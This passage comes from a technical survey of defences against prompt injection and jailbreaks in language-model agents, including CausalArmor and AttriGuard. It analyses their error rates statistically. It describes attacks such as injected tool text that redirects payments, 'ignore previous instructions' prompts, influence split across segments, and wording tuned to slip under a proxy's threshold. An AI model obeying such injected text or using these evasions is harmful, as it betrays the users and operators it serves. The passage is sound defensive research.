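If the software deletes the top five tokens, it removes "not", and the assistant may send the report. If "not" and "today" swapped ranks, the software would remove "today" instead, and the assistant would not send the report. A 1% difference between two scores can therefore reverse the meaning of the request.

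Shrinking makes this mistake less serious. With $\beta = 0.3$, "not" stays in its position, and its embedding keeps its direction and 30% of its length, so the model may still process the word correctly. With $\beta = 0.5$, the embedding keeps half its length. But shrinking preserves an attacker's tokens in the same way, which may be why most attacks on Vicuna still succeeded at $\beta = 0.5$.

The cutoff still causes a jump, because the software multiplies one word's embedding by 0.3 and leaves the other unchanged. A graded rule would avoid this. For example, the multiplier could fall linearly from 1 at a score of 0.30 to 0.3 at a score of 0.50. The multipliers for "not" and "today" would then be 0.608 and 0.622, so swapping the two would make almost no difference. Hu and colleagues used the same $\beta$ for every selected token.

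The ranking may also be a poor guide to what shrinking does. For small changes, shrinking token $i$ changes the log-probability of the agreeing reply by about

$$-(1-\beta)\,x_i \cdot g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that token. This depends on the angle between the gradient and the embedding, but the score uses only the gradient's length. Suppose both embeddings in the example have length 1. If the gradient for "not" is at right angles to its embedding, shrinking "not" has almost no effect on the agreeing reply. If the gradient for "today" points the same way as its embedding, shrinking "today" with $\beta = 0.3$ makes the reply about 25% less likely. If it points the opposite way, shrinking makes the reply about 33% more likely. These figures are only rough, because removing 70% of an embedding is not a small change.

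### Gradient-guided suppression of image tokens

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar defence for models that read images. An attacker can change an image so slightly that people do not notice, yet make the model write text the attacker has chosen. The model converts the image into a series of tokens. When the researchers masked a short stretch of these tokens, it usually made no difference to the attack, but masking a few particular stretches stopped it. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, therefore sets the highest-scoring 5% of image tokens to zero.

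The gradient for the attacker's whole text would be slow to compute. A faster option is to use only the first token of the answer, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this can carry very little information about the attack. The problem arises when the attacker's text starts with the same token that the model would have written anyway, such as "I". If the model gives this token a probability of $p$, the gradient is

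$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\bigl(\nabla z - \overline{\nabla z}_{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the token's logit and the last term is the weighted average of the logit gradients of all other tokens. With $p = 0.99$, the factor in front is only 0.01. This factor is the same for every image token, so it does not change the ranking. The ranking fails because the remaining gradient mostly reflects why the model would start with "I" for any similar image. It contains little about what makes the model continue with the attacker's text.

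Token Highlighter should be less exposed to this problem because it uses a whole sentence, so the later words also contribute to the score.

To solve this, the researchers score each image token by how strongly it affects the length of $h_1$, the model's internal vector just before it predicts the first token. They prove that this gives nearly the same ranking as the gradient for the whole text. However, the proof assumes that the direction in which $h_1$ would have to change to affect the rest of the attacker's text is roughly parallel to $h_1$, which may not be true.

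When the first tokens differed, 0.91% of attacks succeeded with either score. When they matched, 30.91% succeeded with the first-token score and 24.55% with the new one. These percentages are consistent with 34 and 27 successes in 110 attempts, so the improvement could be due to chance.

In the main tests, across three models and five attack goals, the defence cut average attack success rates from over 90% to below 2%. The main text reports virtually no loss on ordinary tasks, but an appendix shows a larger loss for one model. Its score on the general benchmark MM-Vet fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy on a test of small details in large images fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Like Token Highlighter, the defence edits a fixed share of every image, including harmless ones.

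### Attention-based removal of injected tokens

A trained detector can leave most harmless text unchanged. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Rennervate, which removes injected instructions from outside content. It measures the attention from the first 32 tokens of the model's answer to each token of the content. A small neural network, trained on 100,000 labelled examples, uses these measurements to predict whether each token belongs to an injected instruction.

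Rennervate averages the network's outputs over five neighbouring tokens, which smooths out isolated errors. It then deletes every token that still looks injected, and reports an attack if more than five such tokens occur in a row.

Across five models, the detector reported an attack in 0.46% to 2.42% of harmless texts. These rates may understate how often it edits harmless text, because the published algorithm, when deletion is switched on, also deletes runs of five or fewer tokens from texts it reports as clean. A harmless email could lose a few words without counting as a false alarm. The algorithm also never counts a run that continues to the end of the text, which is probably a mistake.

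Before the defence, between 60.8% and 85.9% of 1,000 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Afterwards, at most 0.2% did. Answers based on the cleaned text won 43.6% to 46.8% of comparisons with answers based on the original text without an injection, where equal quality would give 50%, so the removal slightly reduced answer quality.

The main uncertainty is whether new text resembles the training examples. The detector's accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 100% on five task combinations that were not in its training data, compared with 97.9% to 99.6% on the original test. Zhong and colleagues could measure these errors because they knew which texts contained an injection. A filter's operator could do the same with labelled examples of the emails or web pages to be filtered.

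### A cutoff tuned to F1

A defence that does not use a fixed share needs another way to set its cutoff. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) used a baseline that estimated Shapley values with SHAP to score each word by its contribution to a classifier's prediction that a prompt was unsafe. They chose the cutoff with the highest word-level F1 on a development set and applied it to the test prompts.

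F1 combines the share of marked words that are truly unsafe with the share of unsafe words that the method marks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of unsafe words marked correctly, $FP$ is the number of harmless words marked by mistake, and $FN$ is the number of unsafe words missed.

F1 gives wrongly marked words and missed words the same weight, although one kind of error may do far more damage. Suppose a test set contains 100 unsafe words. One cutoff marks 100 words, 70 of them correctly, and a lower cutoff marks 160 words, 91 of them correctly. Both have an F1 of 0.70. If a filter deleted the marked words, the first cutoff would remove 30 safe words and leave 30 unsafe ones, while the second would remove 69 safe words and leave 9 unsafe ones. The section on how much uncertainty is acceptable sets cutoffs by the harm each kind of error does.

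F1 also doesn't reflect how errors are distributed across prompts. Thirty wrong removals could ruin one prompt or slightly damage thirty. It doesn't reflect how uncertain each score is either, so a word barely above the cutoff counts the same as one far above it. Most importantly for a filter, it doesn't measure whether removing the marked words changes the model's answer.

LEG, the guardrail that Islam and Surdeanu propose, is a small model trained to judge prompts and mark the words that make them unsafe. With the larger of two classifiers, the SHAP baseline had F1 scores of 45.9%, 39.9% and 21.5% on three datasets, while LEG had 79.6%, 75.8% and 66.0%.

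The comparison favours LEG because GPT-4o-mini labelled the words in both LEG's training data and the test data. SHAP measures which words influenced the classifier, and these need not be the words GPT-4o-mini would choose. The labels are also uncertain. A human expert labelled 50 prompts from each dataset, and the expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini had a Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to label "kill" or "kill someone". A filter that deleted the labelled phrases would therefore leave different text depending on whose labels it followed.

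A masking test is more relevant to filtering. The researchers masked the words that LEG had marked most confidently and had it judge the prompts again. On one dataset, its F1 for detecting unsafe prompts fell from 87.8% to 66.1% with one word masked and to 37.8% with three, so the marked words did affect LEG's decisions. A filter's designer could choose a cutoff by running a similar test on the protected model and counting how often removing the marked words prevents a harmful answer and how often it spoils a harmless one.

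## CausalArmor: rewriting text that outscores the user's request

CausalArmor protects agents against indirect prompt injection. It compares the influence of each piece of outside text with that of the user's request, rather than using a fixed share of the prompt or a fixed cutoff. Kim and colleagues built it on the idea that a successful injection influences the agent's action more than the user's request does. For example, an agent normally sends money mainly because the user asked it to, but during an attack some outside text supports the payment more than the request does.

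### From a proposed action to a rewritten text

CausalArmor checks a proposed action only when the action is privileged, such as writing a file, sending a message or running a program, and the agent has read something from outside. It does not check searches or other reading.

For a privileged action $Y$, the software computes a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each outside segment. In the experiments, a segment is the whole result of one tool call. The score of $X$, which is either the request or one segment, is

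$$\bar\Delta_X(Y) = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

where $C$ is everything in the agent's context and $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in the action. If deleting the request lowers the log-probability of a 40-token payment by 12, the request scores 0.30. An agent that has read 20 tool results needs 22 versions of the context: the full one, one without the request and one without each result. A model can process all of them in a single batch.

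The software then applies the flagging rule from the first section to every segment $S$:

$$\bar\Delta_S(Y) > \bar\Delta_U(Y) - \tau$$

where $U$ is the user's request and $\tau$ is the margin. If it flags nothing, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the experiments, rewrites each flagged segment to remove commands and keep relevant facts. A wrong flag therefore does less damage than a wrong deletion, because a rewritten email can still contain the account number the agent needs.

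Finally, the software masks the agent's reasoning after the first flagged segment, replacing it with a placeholder. Kim and colleagues show why with a landlord's notice about a rent increase. An attacker has added a claim that the notice is only a preview and that the agent must send a payment to see the rest. Rewriting the notice removes this claim, but the agent has already written in its reasoning that it must pay, and it still pays. With the reasoning masked, it updates the rent instead. Without masking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

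The agent then uses the cleaned context to propose a new action. The published algorithm executes this action without scoring it, so a command that remains after the rewriting is not checked again.

### What the margin does

Suppose the user's request scores 0.30. With $\tau = 0$, the software flags segments that score above 0.30. With $\tau = 0.1$, the threshold drops to 0.20, so the software also flags text with somewhat less influence than the request. With $\tau = -0.1$, the threshold rises to 0.40, so outside text can outscore the request by up to 0.1 without being flagged. A very large margin makes the software rewrite everything, and a very negative one disables the defence.

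Dividing by the length of the action makes no difference when the margin $\tau$ is 0, because it divides both sides by the same number. It matters at other margins, where the same $\tau$ corresponds to a larger difference in log-probability for a longer action. For example, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of 4 for a 40-token action and 20 for a 200-token one.

Because the comparison covers the whole action, it can miss an attack on one part of it. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay Alice, and an injected sentence changes only the account number. Deleting the request makes the whole payment unlikely and lowers its log-probability by 12. Deleting the injected sentence affects only the account number and lowers the payment's log-probability by 10. The scores are 0.30 and 0.25, so with a margin of zero, the payment goes to the attacker. A margin of 0.1 would catch the attack, but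 would also flag any harmless tool result that scored above 0.20.

Kim and colleagues report that a margin of zero already brought attack success close to zero, and that higher margins gave stricter security with little loss on ordinary tasks. In *Causal Armor*, a conference presentation of the work, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) describe the system as safest but slow and less useful when the margin is so high that the system rewrites every tool result. For a given action, raising the margin never reduces the number of flagged segments. Attack success and benign utility can still move in either direction, because each extra rewrite may remove a command or damage a fact the agent needs.

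### Results on AgentDojo and DoomArena

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 629 injection tasks for agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. Kim and colleagues tried the benchmark's standard attack text and two that Gemini-3-Pro designed, in case the models had already seen the standard one in training. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the three texts, and the benign utility. PromptArmor is a defence that cleans every tool result.

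| Agent | No defence | CausalArmor | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% / 53.6% | 0.5% / 56.3% | 0.3% / 41.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2% / 89.4% | 0.2% / 82.5% | 0.0% / 74.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 6.5% / 92.8% | 0.1% / 86.6% | 0.2% / 77.3% |

CausalArmor and PromptArmor stop about the same number of attacks, so the benefit of attribution is on ordinary tasks. CausalArmor made these 22% to 30% slower, while PromptArmor made them 78% to 144% slower and agents using it completed fewer of them. CausalArmor still lowered the benign utility of the two stronger agents by 6 to 7 points. AgentDojo has only 97 harmless tasks, so Gemini-3-Pro's loss is six tasks. The standard error is about 4 points if the runs are independent, so the true loss could be anything from zero to about 15 points.

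DoomArena is a harder benchmark in which the attacker is a language model. The attacker reads the conversation between a shop's agent and a customer, then adds injections tailored to that conversation to the product database. It can also delete information the agent needs. Kim and colleagues ran 115 retail tasks five times with Gemini-3-Pro.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Relative time on harmless tasks |
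|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.87% | 73.57% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.70% | 65.04% | 1.06 |
| PiGuard, a trained classifier | 5.57% | 55.13% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.65% | 70.96% | 1.38 |

The fall in attack success is far too large to be due to chance. The loss of 2.6 points in benign utility is less certain, because the paper does not define the ± values it reports with each figure. The loss is about 3.5 standard errors if these values are standard deviations over the five runs, but only about 1.6 if they are standard errors.

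Ahad and colleagues reconstructed CausalArmor without access to the original code. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 3.4% of attacks succeeded and benign utility was 51.5%. Protection was similar to the original results, though not as good.

### Scores from a smaller model

CausalArmor scores a fixed action by its log-probability, which avoids most decoding noise. Since commercial services usually do not reveal these probabilities, Kim and colleagues compute the scores with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a proxy. The scores therefore describe what would make Gemma take the action rather than what made Gemini take it.

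The researchers tested this substitution by running the whole defence with proxies of different sizes from the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with Gemini-3-Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. Gemma models, which are related to Gemini, gave the best balance of security and speed. The paper calls the larger proxies comparable to an "oracle" that uses the agent's own scores, but nobody could compute those scores for Gemini. The presentation more cautiously describes how well a proxy represents the larger model as the "remaining open question".

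Attack success is also a one-sided test of a proxy, because a proxy that flagged almost everything would do very well on it. The comparison includes speed, which partly reflects unnecessary rewriting, but not how often each proxy flagged harmless text.

Kim and colleagues' main evidence that scores transfer between models comes from *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), which reported a correlation of 0.94 between leave-one-out scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation was 0.88. All three models were from the same family, and the task was answering questions from Wikipedia paragraphs. Proxies from other families did somewhat worse.

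Scores for individual segments can also be wrong even when the correlation is high. The sentences with unusually high scores matter most to a filter. Liu and colleagues identified these sentences using the large model and found that 85% of them were among the 8-billion-parameter proxy's top ten, out of about 41 sentences per prompt.

Transfer from open to closed models looks much weaker. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences from yes-or-no reading questions and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer. They included closed GPT and Gemini models with enough available probabilities to calculate this. The median squared correlation between open and closed models' scores was 0.40 (range 0.03 to 0.56), whereas a correlation of 0.94 is 0.88 when squared. The models agreed better on the answers, with a median of 0.67, so a proxy that gives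 the same answers as the agent may still depend on different sentences.

CausalArmor uses only whether a segment scores above or below the flagging line. If the distance to the line is roughly normally distributed around zero under both models, the proxy and the agent would put a segment on opposite sides about 11% of the time at a correlation of 0.94, and about 28% of the time at a squared correlation of 0.40. They would disagree much less often on obvious attacks, which score far from the line. Neither study measured tool calls or injected commands, so these percentages only indicate how much the estimate depends on which study is used.

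In experiments by Ahad and colleagues, two proxies disagreed on actual tool calls. At a margin of zero, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 41 of 96 harmless cases and Gemma 3 12B flagged 53. A constant correction would not make them agree, because which proxy's score shifts more depends on the action. When the action was adding a user to Slack, moving a needed value from the user's request to a tool result shifted the score by an average of 1.49 under Llama and 0.70 under Gemma. For adding someone to a calendar event, the shifts were 1.31 under Llama and 1.55 under Gemma.

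Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, propose testing a proxy before relying on it. On up to 50 inputs, they measure how well the proxy's attributions and the large model's own attributions each predict the large model's behaviour. They accept the proxy for a task only if a paired t-test at 99% confidence shows that its attributions are, on average, at least 90% as accurate as the large model's. For each new input, they also check that both models give the same output. Their software repeats the t-test after every new input, which makes the test's real error rate higher than its nominal rate, as with the sequential tests in the StableSHAP section.

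CausalArmor has no such check, but its operator could add one. This would involve taking a few hundred recorded decisions, deleting one tool result at a time, and running the real agent repeatedly to count how often it still proposes the action. Comparing these counts with the proxy's flags would show how often the proxy wrongly flags a tool result and how often it misses one. Kim and colleagues recommend rechecking the proxy regularly, because a change in formatting can alter its errors.

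### False flags across many segments

CausalArmor compares two estimates and acts on the result, but it has no error estimate for either. It treats a segment that falls below the threshold by 0.001 the same as one that falls below it by 1.

Suppose an operator has measured the error in the difference between a segment's score and the line, and every harmless segment's true position is two standard errors below the line. If the errors are normal, the software wrongly flags any given segment 2.3% of the time. An agent that has read 20 harmless tool results gives it 20 chances to make this mistake. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong flag is

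$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^{20} \approx 0.37$$

A margin that looks safe for one segment can therefore lead to unnecessary rewriting in more than a third of long tasks. Keeping the probability of any wrong flag at 5% would require the segments to be 2.8 standard errors below the flagging threshold.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the software compares all 20 segments with the same user score. If that score is too low, the threshold is too low for every segment. When half of the error variance comes from the user's score, the probability of at least one wrong flag falls to about 20%. The average number of wrong flags stays the same, so they tend to occur several at a time.

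Lowering the margin reduces wrong flags but lets more attacks through. The next table adds one malicious segment whose true position is two standard errors above the original line, again under the assumption of independent errors.

| Change in margin | At least one of 20 harmless segments flagged | Malicious segment missed |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error lower | 3% | 16% |
| None | 37% | 2.3% |
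| One standard error higher | 97% | 0.1% |

Kim and colleagues did not publish the measurements needed to make such a table for real prompts. If attacks score as far above the user's request as the plots in their paper suggest, an operator could lower the margin a little and miss few attacks. The first one missed would be the attack that changes only an account number.

Random error is probably not the main cause of wrong flags. In a separate set of 26 harmless decisions, Ahad and colleagues' reconstruction triggered the defence in 18 and rewrote 53 of 96 tool results. Rewriting took about 2.4 seconds on average. These flags mostly come from the validity problem described in the first section, because agents often need values from legitimate tools. In the matched cases, with a margin of zero, the defence flagged 62.5% of authorised actions and 75% of unauthorised ones with Llama, and 73%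 and 92% with Gemma, so more precise scores would not separate the two groups much better.

The utility figures suggest that the system tolerates many wrong flags because the rewriting usually keeps the facts. The harm from a wrong flag then depends largely on the model that does the rewriting. Ahad and colleagues did not measure whether unnecessary rewrites made any tasks fail.

### What the exponential bound assumes

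Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds during a task of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

where $M$ is the number of malicious actions available. The limit holds under two conditions. First, if someone deleted the rewritten segments altogether, the agent would prefer the user's action to every malicious one, by at least $\beta$ in log-probability. Second, the rewritten segments must support the user's action more than any malicious one, by at least $\gamma$. Both gaps must be positive at every step.

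The proof adds the two gaps. If the log-probability of the right action exceeds that of a malicious one by at least $\beta + \gamma$, the malicious action's probability is at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. Summing over all malicious actions and all steps gives the formula.

The limit is useful only when the gaps are large. With 10 steps, 20 malicious actions and a combined gap of 5, the limit is 1.35, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising the combined gap to 10 lowers the limit to 0.9%. The number of malicious actions, $M$, is also hard to determine. Kim and colleagues count tools, but the same payment tool can pay Alice or an attacker, and counting every possible recipient would make $M$ enormous.

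The probability in the formula refers to the agent's random choice of action once both conditions hold. It does not express confidence in the attribution scores, because the formula does not include the scores, their errors, or $\tau$. Nobody estimates $\beta$ or $\gamma$ from data and puts an interval around them. The supporting evidence is indirect. Agents do well on harmless tasks, and plots show the user's request regaining its lead after rewriting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the plots do not estimate $\gamma$ for every malicious action.

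An error in the scores can make the conditions fail. If the proxy misses the injected text, the software rewrites nothing. With no rewritten segment to favour the user's action, $\gamma$ cannot be positive, and the formula does not apply to the missed attack.

### Influence spread over several segments

Of the limits Kim and colleagues list, the most important for attribution is that an attacker could divide the influence among several segments. Suppose deleting the user's request lowers the score by 0.10, and four tool results each contain part of an attack. Deleting any one of the four lowers the score by 0.08, so CausalArmor with a margin of zero flags none of them. If the effects add up, deleting all four would lower the score by 0.32, more than three times the effect of deleting the request.

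Kim and colleagues consider such attacks difficult to write. In the multi-step attacks they examined, the preparation was spread out, but a single sentence still triggered the privileged action and scored far above the user's request. To cover the worst case, they suggest testing groups of segments, for example with Shapley-style methods. That would take more model runs and add sampling error, which leave-one-out scores avoid.

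Repeated instructions also weaken CausalArmor's scores, as they do any leave-one-out score, and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel strongly recommend removing duplicates before scoring. The agent can create a duplicate itself by restating an injected command in its reasoning. Deleting the tool result then leaves the restated command in place, so the action's probability barely changes. The published algorithm masks this reasoning only after flagging something. The causal-armor package, an unofficial implementation, also masks it before computing the scores, which should make such injections easier to detect.

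An attacker who knows which proxy the system uses can also test different wordings on that model until one scores below the threshold. This would make the errors systematic, and the calculation with 20 segments would no longer describe how often the defence fails. The DoomArena attacker adapted its text to the conversation, but the paper does not describe an attacker who could see the scores. Kim and colleagues advise operators to keep the proxy secret or change it from time to time, and to use CausalArmor alongside restricted tool permissions and user confirmation for risky actions.

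## AttriGuard: blocking actions that fail a repeat run

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests a tool call by rewriting the outside text to read less like instructions and then running the agent again. If the agent proposes the same call, the software executes it. Otherwise, the software blocks it. Unlike CausalArmor, which needs log-probabilities and a margin, AttriGuard needs only the agent's tool calls, so it works with commercial models. But an agent's choices are partly random, so AttriGuard can block a harmless call that fails to reappear by chance.

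### What changes in the repeat run

A second language model rewrites the text at one of three levels. Level 1 turns code-like structures, such as a data record with an amount and a recipient, into ordinary sentences. Level 2 also turns commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report. Level 3 also removes reasons for acting, such as a claim that the task cannot continue without a payment. He and colleagues used level 2 in their main tests. The agent still uses the original text for its actual task, because rewriting can lose details it needs.

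Ideally, the software would measure how much the outside text's power to command raises the probability of a call $c$:

$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of the call with the original text, and $p_0(c)$ is its probability with text that informs the agent but cannot direct it. AttriGuard uses a single yes-or-no observation instead. If the agent would make a harmless call in 95% of reruns, the software blocks it 5% of the time, and the result does not show that the block was due to chance.

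An earlier defence, *MELON* (2025), uses the opposite criterion. As *MetaPI* (2026) describes it, MELON hides the user's task, gives the agent the accumulated tool results, and flags a proposed call if the agent makes a similar one in the hidden-task run. If a malicious call fails to reappear by chance, MELON therefore lets it through, whereas AttriGuard blocks it. MELON reduces the risk of missing such calls by storing every call from the hidden-task runs and comparing new proposals with all of them.

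### Three protections against false alarms

An agent that has to find a hotel and a restaurant might look up the hotel first in the original run and the restaurant first in the rerun. If the rerun continued on its own path, its calls would stay in a different order from the original's, and the software would block harmless calls. AttriGuard therefore starts every rerun from the original run's past actions and changes only the outside text. He and colleagues call this teacher-forced replay. Their ablation, which changes one part of the system at a time, does not test the system without this replay, so its contribution is unknown.

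The second protection is tolerant matching. A call fails if the rerun contains no call to the same tool, and passes if the tool and its arguments match, apart from formatting. If only the tool matches, a language model compares the two calls and checks whether the original still fits the user's task. Two drafts of the same email can therefore match, but a payment to a different account should not.

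This judge also adds some randomness. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran AttriGuard with an open model and found 16% instability in its verdicts on identical inputs. Running the judge several times would reduce this instability without rerunning the agent.

As a third protection, AttriGuard instructs the agent in both runs to propose all independent calls at once. Otherwise, the agent might propose three independent calls together in the original run but only one in the rerun, leaving the others for later. A step-by-step comparison would then block the two calls missing from the rerun.

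### What the ablation can show

He and colleagues tested variants of the system with GPT-4.1-mini and one type of attack. The test apparently covered only the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/34 for ordinary tasks and 1/230 for attacks, and the table converts them to counts.

| Version | Ordinary tasks completed, of 34 | User tasks completed under attack, of 230 | Successful attacks, of 230 |
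|---|---|---|---|
| Default, level 2 | 24 (70.59%) | 154 | 0 |
| Exact matching only | 22 (64.71%) | 145 | 0 |
| No batching instruction | 23 (67.65%) | 148 | 1 |
| Level 1 rewriting | 26 (76.47%) | 160 | 28 |
| Level 3 rewriting | 23 (67.65%) | 155 | 0 |
| Agent works only from rewritten text | 21 (61.76%) | 125 | 0 |

Exact matching cut benign utility by 5.88 percentage points, or two tasks. Even if those two tasks went from success to failure and none went the other way, two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Under attack, exact matching reduced the number of completed tasks by nine out of 230, which is about 0.9 standard errors if the runs are independent. Tolerant matching probably helps, since there is a clear reason why it should, but we can't tell from these data how much. The evidence for the batching instruction is even weaker.

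The effect of the rewriting level is much clearer. Twenty-eight attacks succeeded at level 1 and none at level 2. Under attack, the agent completed 29 fewer tasks when it worked from the rewritten text, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which supports the decision to use that text only for checking.

### Zero successes in 882 attacks

The main tests used 92 ordinary tasks and 882 attacks from AgentDojo. He and colleagues excluded 62 other attacks as outside the system's scope, such as those where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. Without a defence, the average success rate across four types of attack was 16.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, no attack succeeded on either model.

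Benign utility rose from 53 to 62 tasks with Gemini and fell from 55 to 50 with Llama. These changes are about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors if the runs are independent, so both could be due to chance. CaMeL, which plans its actions before reading outside text, also stopped every attack but completed only 35 tasks with Gemini and 34 with Llama.

Zero observed successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the attacks are independent, the probability of seeing no success in 882 attempts is $(1-p)^{882}$. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 2.5%:

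$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/882} \approx 0.42\%$$

The interval for each type of attack therefore runs from 0 to 0.42%. It is probably too narrow, because the 882 attacks reuse the same 92 user tasks. If attacks on the same task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 92 independent results, and the upper limit would be 3.9%.

Many of the attacks would also have failed without a defence. On Gemini, the simplest type, which tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, succeeded only 13 times out of 882. If AttriGuard faced only 13 attacks that could have worked, stopping them all is compatible with missing up to 25% of such attacks. A more convincing type, which poses as an important message from the user, succeeded 291 times without a defence, so the corresponding upper limit is 1.3%.

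On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, AttriGuard reduced the average attack success rate with GPT-4.1-mini from 87.9% to 40.4%. He et al. explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it.

### Attackers who know the defence

He and colleagues also tested an automated attacker that knew how AttriGuard worked and could revise the attack text up to 200 times. They drew 61 cases at random from AgentDojo and used level 3 rewriting, so they did not measure performance at the default setting.

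| Agent | Success rate | Apparent count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.56% | 4 of 61 | 1.8% to 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.84% | 6 of 61 | 3.7% to 20.2% |

On Gemini, PromptArmor, the best of the three other defences tested, let through 18 of the 61 attacks, and MELON let through 50. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase the success rate against AttriGuard.

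In all the successful attacks, the attacker's goal could pass as a reasonable step in the user's task. The agent did not need a command from the outside text to pursue that goal, so it made the same call again after the text was rewritten. The attack success rate in real use would therefore depend heavily on how closely attackers' goals resemble ordinary work.

### False alarms add up over a task

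AttriGuard maintained benign utility in most settings, but Llama's fell by about 20% on travel tasks. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of these tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls, and to Llama's less stable choices over long sequences. If the figure means percentage points, Llama completed about four fewer of the benchmark's 20 or so travel tasks.

They had set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seeds, but still saw occasional differences between runs, for the reasons given in the llmSHAP section. Other agent tests have the same problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation in agents' scores and sometimes increased it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points between runs at temperature 0, based on 60,000 runs on a programming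 benchmark.

False alarms add up over calls as they do over segments in CausalArmor. If the software wrongly blocks 5% of harmless calls and errors are independent, it blocks at least one call in 60% of harmless tasks with 18 calls. Even a rate of 1.2% per call would affect about a fifth of such tasks. To affect no more than 5% of them, the rate must be at most 0.28% per call. To establish that with the same kind of interval as before, an operator would need to see about 1,300 harmless calls with no wrong blocks.

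The 5% in this example is realistic for at least one kind of task. Louck and colleagues had an agent choose between software packages based on their descriptions, and AttriGuard disturbed 24 of 348 harmless choices (6.9%, 95% interval 4.7% to 10.1%). The rate may be lower in tasks where the right choice depends less on outside text.

He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an 18-call task would produce 0.9 unnecessary questions on average, which may lead users to approve calls without reading them.

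### Voting over several reruns

AttriGuard reruns each step once. It could instead block a call only if the call fails to reappear in two reruns. If a harmless call has a 5% chance of failing each rerun, it fails both with probability $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, and the chance of wrongly blocking at least one of 18 harmless calls falls from 60% to about 4%.

However, a malicious call then gets through if it reappears in either rerun. If it reappears in 2% of reruns, the chance of missing it rises to $1-0.98^2$, or nearly 4%. A majority vote over three reruns reduces both kinds of error but takes more computation.

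| Rule for blocking a call | At least one wrong block in 18 harmless calls | Malicious call missed | Average reruns per harmless call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one rerun | 60% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Fails both of two | 4.4% | 4.0% | 1.05 |
| Fails at least two of three | 12% | 0.12% | 2.10 |

The averages assume that the software stops as soon as the outcome is certain. Requiring two failures adds few reruns, because most harmless calls reappear in the first rerun and need no second one. The majority vote always needs at least two reruns. The number of reruns matters because AttriGuard already made tasks take about three times as long in tests under attack.

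These figures assume that errors are independent, both across reruns of the same call and across different calls. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. AttriGuard stores the rewritten text and reuses it, so if the rewriting loses an account number, every rerun will lack it. The agent would also make some harmless calls only half the time, and those calls are likely to fail repeatedly.

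Even a modest correlation between reruns removes much of the benefit. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) ran the same attacks twice on a small Qwen model and describes the attempts as close to independent. Their dispersion ratio was 1.24, where 1 would mean independence. With two attempts per prompt, this ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. If harmless calls had the same correlation, 1.4% of them would fail both reruns instead of 0.25%, and the chance of wrongly blocking at least one of 18 calls would be 22% instead of 4%.

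An operator can measure this by rerunning a few hundred harmless calls twice and counting how often both reruns fail. Producing a new rewrite for each rerun would make the failures more independent, but it would require another call to the rewriting model.

### Errors that voting cannot correct

Rerunning the agent more times does not help if the rewritten text still leads it to the wrong action. Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on their matched cases, where it blocked 113 of 240 attempts at authorised actions and 87 of 240 attempts at unauthorised ones. The block rate was 10.8 percentage points lower for unauthorised actions (95% interval from 36.3 points lower to 14.6 points higher), so the test does not show that AttriGuard blocks them more often than authorised ones.

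The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. But 138 of the 240 unauthorised actions reappeared exactly in the rerun and passed without reaching the judge, as did 70 of the authorised actions. Voting over several reruns would not block an action that reliably reappears.

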